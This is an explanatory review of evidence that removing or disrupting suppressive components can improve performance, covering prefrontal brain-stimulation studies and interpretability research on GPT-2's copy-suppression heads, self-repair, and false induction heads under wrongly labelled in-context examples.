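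In their own experiment, Prutean and colleagues trained 30 people on a sequence, then stimulated the left prefrontal cortex, the right prefrontal cortex or a control site at the top of the head. Stimulation made no difference to how much of the learned pattern people used. This is weak evidence against an effect because, with ten people per group, they had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Szücs-Bencze and colleagues later reported. Eleven participants also received weaker pulses than planned because the machine couldn't go any higher.

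In their reply, *Cautious or causal*, Vékony, Ambrus and colleagues (2022) suggest that the effect may depend on the task. They could be right, since the sequence in Prutean's experiment had a different structure and the pulses targeted a different part of the prefrontal cortex. But the claim becomes hard to test if every failure to replicate can be put down to a different task. The remedy is for an independent laboratory to repeat the original experiment exactly.

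The experiments also disagree about which side of the brain matters. In *Inhibiting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex selectively enhances unsupervised statistical learning* (2025), researchers stimulated 95 adults during learning. Stimulating the right side or both sides improved learning, but stimulating the left side did not. In the 101-person study, stimulating the right side had been the least effective. Learning a pattern and retrieving it a day later might depend on different sides, but nobody predicted this. Only the gain from stimulating both sides appears in all three experiments.

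The published record looks too successful. Szücs-Bencze, Vékony and colleagues (2023), in *Modulating Visuomotor Sequence Learning by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, reviewed 17 studies, most with small groups, that applied magnetic pulses to various brain areas. Sixteen reported an effect on learning. If all 17 had looked for a real effect and each had an even chance of detecting it, the probability of at least 16 successes would be about 1 in 7,000. Some failures have probably gone unpublished. Researchers also often test more than one side of the brain, time or measure, which gives each study several chances to find an effect.

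Some of the reported gains may still be real. Most of the 16 effects were losses, so researchers clearly publish those too. Of the eight studies that targeted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, three found worse learning, three found better learning and two found no effect. But if studies are more likely to be published when their results are significant in either direction, the published gains will overestimate the true effect, and some may be noise.

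### Pulses that may not inhibit

Researchers using magnetic stimulation can't be sure that the targeted tissue has stopped working, as a surgeon who removes it can. Some kinds of stimulation are called "inhibitory" mostly because of their effects on the motor cortex, where researchers can measure excitability from the twitch of a muscle. In their 2023 review, Szücs-Bencze and colleagues give several reasons not to assume that the prefrontal cortex responds the same way. The effects vary between people, and from day to day in the same person. They can spread to connected areas, and the other side of the brain may compensate. Brain scans suggest that slow pulses often increase the connectivity between areas rather than decreasing it.

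In *Right hemisphere advantage in statistical learning*, Janacsek, Ambrus and colleagues stimulated the right prefrontal cortex during learning with a current that is supposed to make the cortex more excitable. People did better two hours and 24 hours later. A treatment meant to excite the area and a treatment meant to inhibit it have therefore both improved the same kind of learning. Perhaps one of the treatments doesn't have its intended effect, the area has an optimal level of activity that can be approached from either direction, or one of the results is a false positive. Without a measurement of what the stimulation did to the brain, better learning doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex had been suppressing anything.

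Some evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a magnetic coil. Szücs-Bencze and colleagues cite earlier work in which hypnosis improved statistical learning, and they say hypnosis also reduces the influence of the prefrontal cortex. The Scientist describes an experiment in which adults listened to an artificial language after either magnetic stimulation or a mentally demanding computer task. Both treatments made them better at picking out its words, at least in the answers they gave with low confidence, which the researchers took as a sign of implicit knowledge.

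That choice means a criterion shift could explain the result. If tired or stimulated people become less confident, some words they remember well will move from the confident answers to the unconfident ones. Accuracy among the unconfident answers will then rise even if nobody has learned any more. An improvement across all answers would be more convincing.

### Three explanations and what they predict

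Researchers have offered three main explanations for these gains. One, much like Jackson's, is that the prefrontal cortex exerts top-down control that suppresses habits and other automatic responses, and damage or disruption releases them.

The second is competition between learning systems. Deliberate memory for facts and events may draw on the same resources as automatic pattern learning, including the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Weakening one system would then help the other, even without direct inhibition between them.

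The third explanation, which Reverberi and colleagues gave for the matchstick puzzles, is that a useful constraint happens to be unhelpful on one test. These explanations lead to different predictions about other tasks.

| Explanation | What should improve | What should get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Release from control | Habits and learned patterns in general, while control is weak | Stopping an action, resisting distraction |
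| Competition between systems | Pattern learning, after damage to any part of the rival system | Deliberate memory for facts and events |
| Useful constraint | Problems whose answers break the usual assumptions | Problems whose answers follow them |

The best evidence for release comes from the timing of people's mistakes and hesitations, rather than from brain stimulation. Prutean and colleagues describe experiments in which participants who had learned a sequence met an occasional trial that broke it. On the next trial, they relied less on what they had learned. An unexpected sound had a similar effect. This looks like a control process that responds to surprise by damping habit, roughly as a suppressor should. But reaction times can't show which part of the brain is responsible, and disrupting the prefrontal cortex in their own experiment didn't remove the damping or strengthen the habit.

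The release account also predicts impairments, and these have been hard to find. *No effects of 1 Hz offline TMS on performance* (2023) found that slow pulses on the right prefrontal cortex did not affect how well people could stop an action they had already started. For errors, the data were about seven times more likely if stimulation had no effect than if it had one. Perhaps the pulses didn't weaken control, in which case weaker control can't explain the gains in learning. *Single Session Low Frequency Left Dorsolateral Prefrontal Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2018) reported a result that goes against the release account: people became faster at a letter-detection task with practice after sham stimulation, but not after real stimulation.

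The competition account has a good precedent in amnesia. Kapur and colleagues cite tests on which deliberate and automatic memory lead to different answers and the automatic one is correct. People with amnesia can do better than healthy people on these tests because their deliberate memory interferes less. The stimulation results fit less well. Szücs-Bencze and colleagues had recorded in advance their prediction that weaker control should improve pattern retrieval and impair memory for events. They found only the improvement. Stimulated participants remembered pairs of pictures about as well as the sham group, and the study of 95 adults found no effect on memory for events either.

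The researchers suggest that their picture test may not have required enough deliberate strategy to reveal an impairment. That is possible, but other researchers found a benefit on a test that did require effort. In *Stimulation of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with slow rTMS*, van der Plas and Braun (2021) gave 20 people slow pulses on the left prefrontal cortex while they learned lists of words, and gave another 20 people pulses at the top of the head. The prefrontal group remembered more words. The researchers had first noticed the effect by accident, and they report a replication. If slow pulses can improve deliberate memory as well as pattern learning, it is hard to maintain that improving one impairs the other.

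Losing a useful constraint is still the best explanation for the matchstick results, since it predicted them and also explains why frontal patients do poorly on other kinds of reasoning. It is less clear how this applies to the key-pressing task, which has only four possible answers, none of them unusual. But the researchers who stimulated 95 adults propose something similar. Reaction times varied more in the groups that learned better, and the researchers suggest that these participants explored more widely instead of settling into one way of doing the task.

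Studies of children offer some indirect support for this. Smalle, Panouilleres and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning in the adult brain*, found that disrupting the left prefrontal cortex helped adults learn new word forms, and they relate this to findings that children of eight to eleven sometimes learn such forms better than adults. In one earlier experiment, however, children did better when the syllables of the repeated sequence appeared nowhere else, but not when the filler sequences contained the same syllables in a different order. A limited working memory seems to help with the first kind of material, but not when the learner has to tell similar sequences apart.

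## A GPT-2 attention head that writes against copied words

Researchers who stimulate the frontal cortex can't easily check whether the tissue had been suppressing anything. This is easier to check in a language model, because researchers can inspect every weight of the part they removed. The best understood suppressor in a language model is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Removing the head increases the model's confidence in the right answer on one well-studied test, but makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

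### The indirect object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit difference, the right name's logit minus the other name's. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

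To see which heads mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. All three attend mostly to "Mary", meaning they read mostly from that position, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them name movers.

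The name movers pick "Mary" over "John" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal that "John" has appeared twice, which steers attention away from it. This steering is also inhibition, and the task depends on it. When the researchers replaced these four heads' outputs with ones that marked "Mary" as the repeated name, the logit difference dropped to −3.16, meaning the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

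Swapping out the contribution of head 10.7 or head 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Later papers call them L10H7 and L11H10.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that its behavior has little to do with names. One example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war".

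1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It fits the definition of a suppressor given earlier, with the prediction of a repeated word as the signal.

To see how common this is, they looked at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these, the repeated word was one of the model's top ten candidates before L10H7 acted, one of the two words the head attended to most, and one of the ten tokens whose scores it lowered most. For instance, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predicted a second "Adobe", and L10H7 lowered its score, which made the correct word, "passwords",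 more likely.

### Evidence from the weights

Researchers can study the head's weights across the whole vocabulary, whereas examples from text can mislead because the head might behave differently on words the sample missed. One set of weights, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and another, the OV circuit, determines what it writes. Researchers can express each circuit as a table with a row and a column for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens.

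In the output table, the column for "love" lists how the head would change every token's logit if it attended only to "love". The diagonal entry is the change to the logit of "love" itself. A head that suppresses whatever it attends to should have very negative diagonal entries, and L10H7 does. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about one in 5,000 by chance. On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.24% of the time. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

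In the attention table, the row for "love" shows how strongly the head would attend to each word that could appear in the text if the model were predicting "love". The diagonal entry, where the predicted word and the word in the text are the same, is the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, so the head tends to attend to the word that the model currently predicts.

This result is harder to interpret because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score output words. A head that only searched for earlier copies of the current word might therefore produce a similar table. McDougall and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the table with the current word in place of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head does respond to predictions.

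The head also suppresses variants of the attended word. In 42% of the cases from real text, the attended word was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons".

### How much of the head this explains

To test how much else L10H7 does besides suppress copying, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the ablation keeps what the head reads from the 5% of context words that the model predicts most strongly there, according to the logit lens. It then keeps only the part of this that lowers each word's own logit, and replaces the rest with averages.

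They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are identical:

share explained = 1 − (divergence when only copy suppression remains) / (divergence when the head's whole direct effect is mean-ablated)

The answer was 76.9%. On the hundredth of predictions where the head matters most, it was 88.1%.

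The 76.9% figure warrants a little caution because the same procedure preserved over half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 scored highest. The share also depends on the measure, and fell to 45% when the researchers used the absolute change in loss instead of KL divergence.

A bigger gap is in step two, the attention. We know much less about what triggers L10H7 than about what it writes. The ablation filters the head's attention but otherwise leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't test whether predicting a word is enough to make the head attend to it. A stricter version recalculated the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points toward each predicted word. It preserved just 25% of the head's effect, or 61% once the researchers allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for every token. Something else in the stream also affects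 where the head attends, and the researchers don't know what it is.

### Why removal helps on one test and hurts elsewhere

In the indirect object task, the right answer is always a word that has already appeared. The name movers copy that word and L10H7 partly cancels this copying, so removing L10H7 increases the margin. In ordinary text, however, many copied words would be wrong predictions, and removing the head raises the average loss. The two-part model with invented numbers described earlier has the same trade-off.

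Removing the negative heads improves performance on the task only by making the model more confident in the right name. That name was already ahead almost every time, and the heads don't push it down far enough to change the model's top choice.

The average loss doesn't show how much a head's effect varies between predictions. L10H7 hurts almost as many individual predictions as it helps, and most heads in the last three layers hurt more than a quarter of predictions. A narrow enough test could probably make removing almost any late head look like an improvement.

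McDougall and colleagues also measured overconfidence, the extent to which a model's stated probabilities are more extreme than its record justifies. Most heads increase it. L10H7 reduces it, and also spreads the model's probability over more tokens. Removing the head should therefore leave GPT-2 more overconfident. (A sentence in their appendix says that removal makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts their own measurements and is probably a slip.)

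### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because later heads changed their output and made up for most of the loss. This is called self-repair. It complicates ablation experiments, since a part can look unimportant because other parts compensate when it is removed.

Some of the compensation came from the negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10. With the name movers gone, nothing was promoting "Mary" as strongly, so these heads had less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. This can happen without the heads detecting any damage, because their usual suppression weakens when the signal they respond to is weaker.

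Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues call backup name movers, contributed little to the intact model but began supporting the right name after the removal. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output normally turns the backup heads' attention away from the name being copied. Removing the name movers therefore disinhibited the backup heads, even though name movers would not normally be described as suppressors.

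Backup heads are difficult to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2's heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. This ranking scores 0.60 at picking out the eight backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grows after the name movers are ablated raises the score to 0.94.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that layers compensate for one another in models trained without dropout. On ordinary text, the repair is incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open research model, over a million tokens. Later parts of the network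 compensated for many of the late heads, but a small, noticeable change in the logits remained.

### Gains from removing heads that were helping

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into its sources. They ablated heads that copy the right name and kept accounts as follows:

fall in logit difference = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − rescaling

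The last term comes from the rescaling step before the readout. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, ablating the ten most important copying heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Backup responses accounted for 0.51 of this, and the release of suppression accounted for 0.32.

In some smaller models, the repair was larger than the damage, so removing helpful heads improved performance. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia models of several sizes, removing heads that contributed about 0.8 logits to the right name. The logit difference rose by 0.07 in the 410-million-parameter model and by 0.23 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

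They then repeated the removal while holding other heads at their normal output. Holding only the backup heads made little difference in these two models. When they also held the suppressing heads, the logit difference fell by 0.73 and 0.82, about as much as expected from losing the copying heads with no repair. The improvement therefore came from weaker suppression. The suppressing heads were still in the network, but the researchers had removed the heads that activated them. An experimenter who saw only the higher score might easily have concluded that the removed heads were the suppressors.

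The effect shrinks in larger models. The suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits at 410 million parameters, a quarter of the logit difference, but only 0.2 logits, or 5%, at 12 billion. When Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest recovered all of it and the largest still lost about 0.38. However, they counted two suppressing heads in every model. Larger models have many more heads, so some of the apparent decline could be due to suppression being spread across more of them.

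### One suppressor covering for another

L11H10 is one layer after L10H7 and has much the same function, so each head partly compensates when the other is removed. To see how this affects ablation experiments, suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier layers give a repeated word a logit of 4 and each suppressor removes a quarter of the word's current logit.

| Heads present | Final logit of the repeated word | Rise from ablation |
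|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.25 | – |
| Only the later one | 3 | 0.75 |
| Only the earlier one | 3 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 4 | 1.75 |

Removing both heads raises the logit by 1.75, more than the 1.5 predicted by adding the 0.75 increases from removing each head alone. The single ablations understate the suppression because the remaining head either suppresses more once the other is gone or had less to suppress in the first place.

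McDougall and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They blocked L10H7's output from reaching all later parts of the model but kept its direct effect on the logits. L11H10 should then suppress words that L10H7 had already suppressed, and the loss did rise. When they let L11H10 receive L10H7's output again, the rise was about half as large. The same change made little difference to the KL divergence, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

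### The same heads on other tasks

On some tests, the repeated word is the wrong answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examines prompts that contain a false statement, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, followed by a question about the tower's location. All three name movers favor the false answer. L10H7 and L11H10 most strongly favor the true one, although they too attend mainly to the false word. Ablating these two heads should therefore make GPT-2 less truthful on this test.

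*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that these heads suppress copying in general, so they shouldn't be taken for detectors of falsehood. If so, they would suppress a true statement in the prompt just as readily as a false one. This fits what McDougall and colleagues found in the weights, which contain a rule about repetition but nothing obvious about truth. The heads may also be less specialized in newer models. Dotsinski (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings but found much less specialization among heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

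In GPT-2 Medium, a negative head can help on the indirect object task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that head 19.1 attends only to the second "John" and lowers its logit, which makes it the most important single head for getting the answer right. "Negative" refers only to the sign of what a head writes, so removing a negative head could help or hurt the model.

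Merullo and colleagues then tried a harder task, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colors but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 was nearly idle, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt. When the researchers forced it to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, and the model made no new mistakes. Here, adding suppression improved the model. The researchers had to specify which colors were wrong, so the result shows that the head can make any word it attends to less likely, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could have solved the task unaided.

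### Suppression neurons

Like attention heads, MLPs can suppress tokens. McDougall and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found suppression neurons, which are single MLP units that lower the logits of particular tokens. *The Hydra Effect* reports that late MLP layers suppress whichever token is currently the most probable.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied such units in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted the signal in these core neurons by degrees, using a dose λ that is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. They then measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict:

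contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the core signal, and γ is how strongly it follows that signal. A negative γ means the unit opposes the core neurons.

For 68 of the 81 units tested, the contribution changed steadily with the dose, and 52 of those had a negative γ. If a unit came into action only after the core signal failed, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump. One Gemma-2-9B neuron's contribution to the right verdict rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as the researchers reversed the core signal increasingly strongly. A suppressor should behave this way because it pushes against whichever verdict the core neurons favor, which helps when they favor the wrong one. On the indirect object task, the contributions of seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the researchers could test also changed steadily with the dose, and all seven had a negative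 γ.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that "self-repair" is a misleading name, because the ablation only releases opposition that was already there. This describes L10H7 well, but it may not explain self-repair in general, because they tested only two tasks, and in the chat models they chose units with vocabulary related to truth and falsity.

A network can lower the probability of a right answer without a component that specifically suppresses it. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) prompted GPT-2 Small for the capitals of countries and found that the last layer lowers the probability of the right city. Most of that layer's attention heads promote common tokens such as "and" and "a", while the MLP pushes the prediction toward an average over the training text. Blocking both raised the probability of the right answer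 from 5.53% to 25.93%.

This is a large gain, but neither mechanism is copy suppression, because neither depends on the city having appeared in the prompt. The heads promote other tokens, which makes them competitors. Lv and colleagues modeled the MLP's push as a fixed vector that they could subtract, so it doesn't respond to a particular signal. They measured the gain on questions with a known answer, and the same push toward common words may well be useful when the next word is "and".

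### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces negative heads, which they acknowledge are speculative. One applies only to models that, like GPT-2, use the same vectors for input and output words. Such models have a built-in tendency to predict that the current word will repeat, and negative heads might correct it. But McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate vectors, so this can't be the whole explanation.

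Another theory is that the heads limit overconfidence. Raising a token's logit by a small amount ε lowers the loss by (1 − p)ε if the token is right and raises it by pε if it is wrong, where p is the token's current probability. When p is 0.95, the increase is 19 times as large as the decrease. A head that slightly lowers the logits of predictions this confident would therefore reduce the average loss if more than one in 20 of them were wrong. This is essentially the hedging that Wang and colleagues had guessed at.

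The remaining theory starts from the fact that most words become more likely once a text has used them. A model can therefore do fairly well early in training by predicting repeats, and negative heads might then form to correct the cases where this crude copying goes wrong. L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress function words, which fits this theory because an earlier "of" is weak evidence that "of" will come next. But it also fits the other two theories, because GPT-2's output vectors for function words tend to be short, so the model is less likely to be overconfident about them or to repeat them automatically.

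Evidence from training somewhat favors the copying theory. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training on the indirect object task. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, well below chance, because some heads were already copying the repeated name. Replacing those heads' output with an average improved the logit difference. The head that would later suppress the repeated name gave it less than 1% of its attention at that point, but 85% a thousand steps later, as the model began to recover.

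They also copied only the fully trained head's weights into the early model, which raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. Across three model sizes, this transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the logit gap between the early model and the finished one. This fits the theory's prediction that suppression develops after copying and corrects its errors. However, these heads lower the wrong name's logit, while L10H7 lowers the right name's logit on the same task, so they may have a different origin.

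Gupta and colleagues found that after training, in the four smaller Pythia models they studied, the right name's lead rises above its final value partway through the layers and then falls back. In the two largest, the lead is highest at the last layer. During training, suppression grew roughly in step with this overshoot, which suggests that suppression develops to correct it.

A tiny model trained to sort lists of numbers complicates this account. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports a copy-suppressing head that runs in parallel with the copying head, so it never receives that head's output and can't respond to its mistakes. The suppressing head still forms and seems to fine-tune the model's predictions, which is closer to the overconfidence theory. A direct test would be to change the training data so that a language model learns to copy later than usual,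 and see whether suppression is delayed too.

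## Attention heads that copy wrong examples

L10H7 lowers the scores of words that other heads copy. Some heads copy a wrong answer from the prompt. They raise the wrong answer's score rather than suppress the right one, but removing them can still improve the model.

Many copying heads are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They raise the attended token's logit, so a model that has read "Marie Curie" and reaches another "Marie" will favor "Curie".

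### Examples with the wrong labels

Language models can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. After several film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", a model will usually label the next review in the same way. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when those labels are wrong. They used 14 text classification datasets, on subjects from film reviews to medical questions, and up to 40 examples per prompt. They compared prompts in which every label was correct with prompts in which each class carried another class's label throughout, so positive reviews always appeared as "Negative" and vice versa.

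GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate with 40 wrong examples than with 40 right ones. Answers were scored against the true labels in both cases. The added errors were not just random, because on datasets with more than two labels the model became about twice as likely to choose the particular wrong label that the examples implied.

Any gain is unlikely to come from a general shift toward one label. With two labels, the researchers compared the true label's probability with that label's median probability across the dataset, so a model couldn't score better just by favoring "Positive" more.

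### Accuracy after each layer

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the model would have answered after each layer. Accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples at first, then separated sharply at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with right examples and fall with wrong ones. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers with wrong examples than running the whole model did.

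They call this decline overthinking and found it in all 11 models they tested. It depends partly on the wording of the prompt. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell for 10 of 15 prompt formats.

To find out which parts of the late layers were responsible, they zeroed the attention heads and the MLPs separately. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Labels in the examples | Intact | Late heads zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed |
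|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Wrong | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | Right | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Wrong | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Right | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Wrong | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Right | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

GPT-J is the only model in the table that shows a large effect. It gains ten points with wrong examples and loses one with right examples, and almost all of the gain comes from zeroing the heads. GPT2-XL gains only four points, which is not much when each figure has a standard error of about 1.5. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, doesn't gain at all, perhaps because the researchers zeroed only its heads after layer 32. Stopping the model after layer 27 had beaten the full model on 14 of 16 datasets (including two toy ones), so some of the copying may happen before layer 32.

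### Five false induction heads

An ordinary induction head matches identical tokens. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that match classes instead. When the item to classify is a vegetable, such a head attends to the labels that followed earlier vegetables, even if those labels read "sport". They call these false induction heads and scored every head as follows:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

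With three labels, a head that puts 50% of its attention on the labels of other vegetables and 10% on the remaining labels scores 0.5 − 0.1/2 = 0.45. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the labels scores about zero if the classes are equally common.

The researchers calculated the scores on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, then zeroed GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of its heads. On the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples. Zeroing all the late heads had narrowed the average gap by 40%, from 28.1 points to 16.9, so these five heads seem to account for most of that effect. The researchers chose the heads on one dataset and measured the gain on others, so the gain is not just from picking heads that happened to suit the test datasets.

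The heads' outputs also favor the wrong label, as expected if the heads compete with the right answer. On the toy dataset, they raised the wrong label's logit relative to the right label's by an average of 6.5, compared with −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads. Because this measures only the difference, the heads may also lower the right label's logit. But they select labels by the class of the example, so the same behavior should favor the right answer when the examples are correct.

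The benefit varies between datasets. When every example was wrong, removing the heads closed 32.3% of the gap on AGNews, a set of news articles, and 31.8% on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. When half the examples were wrong, it closed an average of 15.1% of the gap. It closed 66% on a dataset of poems but widened the gap by 20% on a dataset of sentence pairs.

Removing five random heads usually had little effect on the gap between accuracy with right examples and accuracy with wrong ones, and sometimes widened it. But on a paraphrase dataset called MRPC, removing random heads closed 23.2% of the gap while lowering accuracy with right examples by 3.5 points, and a drop like that can narrow the gap by itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports a similar effect, in which ablating most other heads raised a model's in-context learning score because the damage to ordinary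 prediction left more tokens for the context to help with. Such damage isn't the main reason that removing the false induction heads narrowed the gap, since it lowered accuracy with right examples by an average of only 1.3 points. However, one set of random heads is a weak control, and several sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads would have been better.

### Whether the model knows the right answer

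In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J with its late layers zeroed gets 47.7% of answers right after wrong examples and 64.0% after right ones. The wrong labels have therefore already lowered accuracy by layer 16, and the model's intermediate answer after wrong examples is still wrong more than half the time. These results only partly support the researchers' suspicion that the model computes the right answer and copies the wrong one anyway.

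"Overthinking the Truth" also tests whether the model was just learning new names for the classes. It replaces "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset. Accuracy still declined in the late layers, but the intermediate answers were no longer better than chance. The paper concludes that the truth of the labels matters. However, only the examples can make "A" the right label for a positive review, so after wrong examples the intermediate layers had no other source for the "right" answer. The test shows that the intermediate answers depend on what the label words mean. A model could associate "Positive" with positive reviews and still be learning new names for the classes, without registering that the examples are false.

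The evidence in a later study, *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), is weaker than it looks. Liu gave models eight examples that all had the label "cat" and then a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 of 16, and 0% of the time by layer 14. But the test used only descriptions of dogs, so a layer that ranked "dog" above "cat" whatever the description would also score 100%. Accuracy also fell to 49% when the examples had balanced, correct labels, even though there were no false labels to overrule the answer.

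Liu also removed heads from another model, Pythia-1B. Zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and made the model worse when the examples were correct. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a correctly labeled prompt recovered 87.6% of the lost probability. The replacement outputs can carry information about the right answer, so this method may do more than remove a competitor.

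### Off-by-one addition

Heads that carry a pattern from the examples to the answer can also be doing what the user wants. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a new sum such as 3+3, for which the pattern gives 7. After 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B followed the pattern on 86% of problems.

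The researchers traced this ability to six heads that attend to the answers in earlier examples. When they replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from a prompt with ordinary sums, the model got 0% of the off-by-one problems and 100% of the ordinary ones. Replacing six random heads had little effect. By the standards of ordinary arithmetic, accuracy had risen from at most 14% to 100%, a much bigger improvement than any in GPT-J. Yet the model had lost an ability. (As in Liu's experiment, replacing the outputs may do more than deleting them would.)

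These heads differ slightly from GPT-J's. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads because they transmit an operation, "add one", rather than a token. When the researchers added the heads' outputs to a prompt that only required repeating a number, the model's output shifted toward the next number up. The heads have different roles. For example, one promotes the number that is one higher, while a weaker head outside the original six suppresses the unshifted number, so this case involves a little suppression as well as competition.

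The six heads also contribute to other tasks, including a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and addition in base 8. In base 8, the effect of replacing the heads' outputs depends on the test problems. Some sums, such as 60+16=76, are the same in base 8 and base 10. The model wrongly adjusted 7 out of 100 of these before the replacement and none after it. On two kinds of sums that do need adjusting, the model solved 16 and 14 out of 100 before the replacement and none after it. A test using only sums that are the same in both bases would therefore show a seven-point improvement.

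### When following the examples is correct

Other researchers reverse the scoring that Halawi and colleagues used. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) treats following flipped labels as an ability that emerges with scale. A model that did this perfectly would score 0% against the true labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) counts the flipped label as correct and reports that a form of extra training restores this ability after instruction tuning has weakened it. On a task with two labels, when an ablation changes an answer from the flipped label to the true one, the score rises under Halawi and colleagues' method and falls under the reversed one.

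Whether the true label or the flipped one should count as correct depends on what the user intends. The same examples could come from someone who labeled reviews backward by mistake and wants the true label, or from someone who is deliberately defining a new code and wants the flipped one.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences separately. They gave Qwen3-4B the same examples with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and with those labels swapped. They then split the model's preference for the label that the examples taught, measured as a difference in log-probability, into a part R that follows the examples and a part P that follows the meaning of the words:

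normal labels: R + P = 2.87 + 2.52 ≈ 5.4

swapped labels: R − P = 2.87 − 2.52 ≈ 0.35

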